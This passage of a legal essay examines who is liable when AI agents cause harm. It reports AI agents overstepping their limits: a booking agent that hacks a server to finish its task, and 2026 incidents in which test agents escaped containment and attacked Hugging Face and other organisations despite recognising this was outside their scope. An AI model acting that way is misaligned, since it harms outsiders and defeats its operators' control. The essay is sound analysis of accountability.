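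Other protections depend on a human reading the screen. EU law requires online sellers to make consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order means they have to pay, usually with a clearly labelled button. If an AI agent presses the button, the consumer may never see it. According to Mondaq's guide, it is similarly unclear whether a consumer whose AI agent accepted terms of use received notice or gave informed consent. If a court decided that only a human can acknowledge the obligation to pay, sellers could enforce hardly any consumer purchases made by AI agents. But accepting the agent's click would mean that the button no longer protects consumers who never saw it. A better rule would require the AI agent to show its user the price and wait for an answer, at least before purchases that the user can't cancel.

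Lawmakers have begun to deal with consumers separately. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote their terms for businesses and warn that consumer contracts would need different ones, because consumer law restricts unfair terms. The ELI's model rules on digital assistants for consumers, adopted in 2025, are non-binding proposals for legislators. They also cover the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant, which UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves out. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) covers, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

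Until such rules apply, treating the agent's action as the consumer's own is fair to an innocent seller but can ultimately be unfair to the consumer. The cheesecake buyer may well owe the airline for the ticket. That is tolerable only if the buyer can realistically recover the money from the company whose software bought it.

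## Who is liable when an agent causes harm or breaks the law

An AI agent can harm people who have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose the wrong gloves in version 2 are latex, and a nurse at Mira's clinic wears a pair to treat Tom, who is allergic to latex. He spends a week in hospital. Tom never dealt with the AI agent, its deployer or its developer. To get compensation, he has to show that the law makes one of them, or the clinic, liable for his injury.

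The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Courts have to apply older rules on negligence, employees and defective products, none of which fits AI agents easily.

### Carelessness

Someone in Tom's position would usually bring a negligence claim. Such a claim generally requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, listed these requirements at a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panel*.

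Tom has a fairly easy case against the clinic, which owes its patients a duty of care and could have checked what was in the boxes. His case against the deployer is harder because the deployer has never heard of him. Courts have sometimes found duties between strangers, but an AI agent can pass through the systems of five companies that don't know about each other. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, recommends a discussion paper on such problems. A working group convened by the Infocomm Media Development Authority published the paper in May 2026.

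The column describes a user who tells her AI agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Its reasoning trail shows that it would normally have checked with her, but it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

In negligence, being able to foresee the general kind of harm is enough. This helps Tom, because anyone who sells purchasing software to clinics can foresee that unsuitable supplies might reach a patient. In the midnight case, the answer depends on how a court describes the harm. The deployer could surely foresee that an AI agent might overstep its task to finish it, but perhaps not that a booking assistant would commit a cyberattack. Each publicised incident makes such an attack easier to foresee, so a defence that was convincing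 in 2025 may fail in 2027.

Causation is harder for outsiders to prove. The cause might be the user's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety rules or something the model learned in training. Identifying it requires logs, training data and proprietary code that an ordinary claimant doesn't have.

Mira herself is also unlikely to recover the €4,800 through a negligence claim, because courts in England and the United States usually don't award compensation for purely financial losses between strangers. She would have to rely on her contract with the deployer.

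If Mira had approved an order that clearly said "latex", Tom could more easily prove that the clinic was careless. The deployer could also argue that asking her was a sensible precaution. The record of her approval would shift liability towards the clinic, though a court can hold both liable. If the prompt had said only "Reorder gloves?", the record would count against the deployer.

### An employer without an employee

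If Jonas, the human purchasing manager, had carelessly ordered the latex gloves, Tom would not have to prove that Mira did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The employer can escape liability if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", for example if he took the company van to visit a friend.

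An AI agent is not an employee and owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't commit a wrong for which an employer could be liable. Dickinson Wright thinks the law's treatment of software as an instrument hurts companies, since they can't claim that a tool acted outside the scope of its employment. Companies do lose that defence, but Tom's case also becomes harder to prove. He had to prove only that Jonas was careless, whereas with software he has to prove that someone at the clinic was careless in choosing, setting up or checking it. A clinic that replaces its purchasing manager with an AI agent could therefore become harder to sue for the same mistake.

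Courts could fix this by holding the clinic liable if a human who placed the same order would have been careless. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argued in 2024 that the law should apply objective standards of behaviour to AI programs, which have no intentions. Under such a rule, the clinic would be liable to Tom with or without Mira's approval.

### Treating the AI agent as a faulty product

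Someone injured by a defective product can often claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announces the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to bring such claims.

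Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools. But Reason also reports that developers would be liable for failing to exercise reasonable care. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, so the bill may be milder than its critics suggest.

Tom would still have to prove a defect. A kettle that explodes is obviously defective, but an AI agent that buys the wrong thing once in a thousand orders may be working as well as such software can. If the faulty stock counter caused the error, his expert could point to it and show that a better one was cheap to build. If the model misread a product page once and then read it correctly in the next hundred tests, the expert would have much less evidence of a defect.

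The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable for defective software. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it doesn't. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. The developer of a defective model can be liable as the maker of a component.

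Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Tom could claim for his injury, but Mira couldn't recover the money the clinic wasted, and a company couldn't recover the cost of a cyberattack. The manufacturer's liability to Tom isn't reduced if someone else contributed to his injury. If Mira approved the latex gloves, Tom could still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which might then seek a share from the clinic.

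Logs required by the EU's AI Act could provide some of the evidence. For high-risk uses, such as prioritising emergency patients or screening job applicants, the Act requires systems to log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs for at least six months. However, the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Buying gloves is probably not a high-risk use, so these duties would probably not apply to it.

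Even where the duties apply, a recorded click would be weak proof of oversight. Under the Act, the overseer should be able to understand the system's output and override it, and the text specifically mentions automation bias.

### What happened in 2026, and when people found out

In 2026, AI agents harmed organisations that had not asked for their services. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) gives most of the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. Anadolu Agency reported when Anthropic made its disclosure and how far back the tests went. Dickinson Wright describes another attack in the table, on the software package registry RubyGems.

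| | Action | Discovery | Attribution | Public acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | The AI agents reached the open internet on 9 July and began the attack on 11 July. | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. | OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. | OpenAI, 21 July |
| **Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models** | Tests going back to April | Anthropic found the intrusions in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. | The same review | Anthropic, 30 July |
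| **RubyGems** | May | The registry had to pause new sign-ups in May. | Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. | OpenAI has said it is investigating. |

Less is publicly known about the Australian case. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Dickinson Wright says that agents targeted an Australian government site containing health information. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

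These delays affect liability because people can't claim for an intrusion they don't know about. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusions themselves, and might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not reviewed its own records.

Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that the agents acted without human approval or step-by-step direction. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned scope. Nobody had been asked to approve the attack, so no approval record could have named a person who authorised it.

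But some earlier decisions can be traced to people. OpenAI chose to test its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment that failed to contain the models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would mean the company knew about the risk, while missing them may only have been careless. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

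The human act that mattered most at Anthropic was apparently a mistake. The company blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. That seems to support a negligence claim, but hardly a hacking charge.

### Foreseeable, though nobody directed it

OpenAI has said that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Both can be right, because someone can foresee a harm without directing it.

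Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state accuses it of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably endangering or obstructing a community. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The state wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, but these remedies would not compensate Hugging Face.

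Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply could help OpenAI show that its precautions matched those of its competitors. But it weakens any argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because OpenAI should have expected a risk that every major AI company had identified. No court has ruled on the case.

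California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It covers the deployer, the developer and Mira, so in a Californian court none of them could answer Tom by saying that the software chose latex by itself.

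AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was also at fault. The deployer could therefore still use Mira's approval to argue that the clinic should bear part of the loss.

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of AB 316. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 29 September that a public interest law group was suing OpenAI as responsible for its agents' conduct. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relies on AB 316, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But it is suing under California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly and without permission" access a system or cause someone else to. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the software's autonomy, but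 the group still needs proof that OpenAI acted knowingly, and that proof is missing.

The group also has to show that the attack harmed it, although it was not the one hacked. It claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

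### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a particular state of mind as well as a harmful act. If Mira told her AI agent to break into a competitor's computer, she would be guilty of hacking because she intended the break-in, even though software carried it out. Criminal liability is harder to assign when the agent breaks in and nobody wanted it to, because a court cannot convict the agent, which is not a person, and the people behind it lack the intention that the offence requires.

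A company doesn't have a mind either, so prosecutors usually need to find an employee whose knowledge or intention counts as the company's. In the Hugging Face case, they could find employees who intended to run a test, but no evidence has emerged that any employee intended to attack an outsider. Speakers at the panel Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its AI agent did something unlawful.

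Some offences require only recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage through unauthorized access to a computer. Mondaq suggests this might apply to a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving its models connected to outside networks. But the access itself must still be intentional, as when a hacker breaks in on purpose and doesn't care what gets damaged.

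The appeals court in the Amazon case treated an AI agent as its user's tool. On that reasoning, since OpenAI was running the agents, their access to Hugging Face's systems might count as OpenAI's own, though it would still be unintended.

A person's approval of an agent's action could provide the missing state of mind. If an engineer reads an agent's request to enter another company's server, understands it and clicks yes, prosecutors have strong evidence of intent, and the engineer is the obvious defendant. If the engineer clicks yes without reading the request, prosecutors could probably prove recklessness at most. This gives companies a bad incentive never to ask staff for approval, because then there is no record of anyone knowing what their AI agents were about to do.

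Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a remedy. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main rules:

- Operators would be liable under the federal hacking law if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
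- Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that, under the first rule, users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". His explanation makes more sense than MeriTalk's own description, which seems to make the AI agent the reckless party, because recklessness is a human state of mind.

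The second rule goes further, because a developer with "reason to know" may not actually have known. The bill could therefore send people to prison for something close to carelessness. It would at least remove the advantage of not finding out what a model can do. A company that tests its models' hacking abilities, as OpenAI did, could hardly say it had no reason to know about them.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the proposal to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars as getaway cars. It also argues that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. The comparison is fair when a person deliberately uses an AI agent for a crime, because that person is like the robber. But nobody deliberately used the agent for a crime at Hugging Face. That case is more like a car driving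 itself out of the factory and into a shop window, and most people would ask the manufacturer to pay for that.

The bill also depends on what courts would accept as reasonable safeguards. Human approval of every action probably can't be the main safeguard. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that AI agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. In those cases, companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

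The bill will lapse unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

### Terms that leave the customer responsible

While the senators want to make developers liable, at least one large AI provider is moving liability to its customers. Dickinson Wright quotes the provider's updated commercial terms, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

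Such a term binds Mira but not Tom, who never agreed to it. If Tom sues the clinic and wins, the term may prevent the clinic from recovering the money from the provider. If Tom sues the provider instead, he can ignore the term. But the provider could make the clinic reimburse it if the contract also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses. Under the EU's new Directive, a contract can't remove the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

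Courts don't enforce every such term. Consumer law often overrides unfair ones, and many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence. But a small clinic that accepted a provider's standard business terms can't count on a court setting them aside.

Providers also publish general warnings that an AI agent may behave unexpectedly. The Business Times column says these warnings help show that a company tried to be careful, but seem inadequate once AI agents can cause serious harm. A warning can also be used against the company that issued it, because it shows that the company foresaw the risk.

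The term "solely responsible" looks fairer when there is a recorded approval. If Mira saw the whole order and accepted it, it's not outrageous for the contract to make her pay. In version 2, the same term makes her pay for ten decisions that nobody at the clinic saw and for a faulty stock counter that only the provider could fix. A more reasonable contract would make the customer responsible for what it approved after being shown the important facts, and the provider responsible for faults in its own software.

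A bill could also define approval for the parties. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the draft AI AGENT Act's rules for an AI agent acting for a platform's customer. The customer would have to authorise the agent expressly, and the agent would have to act in a documented, limited and revocable way. The draft would also give the agent legally recognised duties of loyalty to the customer. If the documented authorisation named the clinic's usual gloves, Mira could show that latex ones were outside the agent's scope.

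### Paying regardless of fault

Some lawyers think certain parties should pay for harm an agent causes even if no one was careless. A column in The Business Times objects that a company that tested its AI agent thoroughly would then face the same liability as one that released a half-finished product, so neither would have a reason to test.

This objection overlooks how many accidents each company would pay for. If testing prevents accidents, the careful company might pay for three and the careless one for thirty, which is a good reason to test. The objection is stronger against a common fund to which every company pays the same amount. The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents. An AI scheme of this kind would need to charge riskier companies more.

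Mira's approval would matter much less under no-fault liability. If the law made the deployer pay for every injury its agent caused, Tom would be compensated without anyone examining what she clicked. The deployer might still use the record of her approval to recover some of the money from the clinic.

### Dogs, wolves and AI agents

Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have taken a model from medieval English law on animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous each one is and whether an identifiable person or organisation can answer for it.

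| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Owners would pay for what their dogs do, and the pit bulls would be regulated more closely. People would mostly tolerate the foxes. The researchers want governments to keep the wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that state an AI agent's owner, identity, permissions and authority. A bill in the House of Representatives would also direct a federal standards agency to write standards for identifying AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).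 The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

The comparison helps explain why an owner can be liable for something nobody ordered. It is less helpful for the hardest case. The magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI built and ran those agents and had the money to pay for the damage. In this comparison, they were escaped pit bulls. Calling them wolves could suggest that nobody owned them, which a company in OpenAI's position might like a court to believe.

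Foresight also mattered in the common law on animals, which traditionally held the owner of an ordinary dog liable for harm he had not carelessly caused only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. Under the same rule, a careful owner of an AI agent would not be liable the first time it caused harm in an unexpected way, but could be liable if it did so again.

An approval would not normally move liability away from the agent's owner, who would be liable because of ownership, as a dog's owner is. But it could make the person who gave the approval liable too. If Mira lent her AI agent to another clinic and someone there approved the latex order, a tag and a record together would show who owned the agent and who approved the order.

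### Companies run by AI agents

Tags work only if somebody can tell one AI agent from another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think this will be difficult because AI agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting AI agent with consistent goals. They want both because people who don't watch their AI agents closely may be unable to control them, and the law would then need a way to influence the agents directly.

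Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would work like this:

1. Identifiable humans own a company that can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI agent that manages the company.
3. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI agents.
4. Every action of the company must carry the certificate. Without it, the company has legally done nothing.
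5. If the company causes harm, it pays from its own assets. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to produce thick identity too. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that wants to keep the company's resources will share control only with agents it can rely on. Companies whose managers choose badly will lose their money and disappear. This is a prediction about how AI agents would respond to incentives, and it might be wrong.

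An A-corp with little money raises the same problem as the AI agent with €500 in its wallet. Relying on a certificate is a more basic weakness. Certificates work for contracts, because a supplier can refuse an order that lacks one. But an AI agent that breaks into a server has no reason to sign the break-in, and the fourth rule might then let the company claim that it had done nothing. The law would need a separate rule for harm caused by unsigned actions, perhaps one based on whose computers ran the agent.

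Arbel and colleagues open with a story in which a user's approval might do little to settle who is liable. In 2030, a user's phone offers to improve her internet connection. She taps "Yes", and many AI agents from several companies start work. When one of them asks whether she wants to review the technical details, she declines. Three months later, two FBI agents come to her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.

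The record of her tap proves that she wanted faster internet, and she may have been careless not to look at the details. It doesn't show that she intended to use anyone else's network, so it would be poor evidence of a crime. The contractor can't tell from it whom to sue, and the AI agent that authorised the connection gave a name and a build number that no company recognises.
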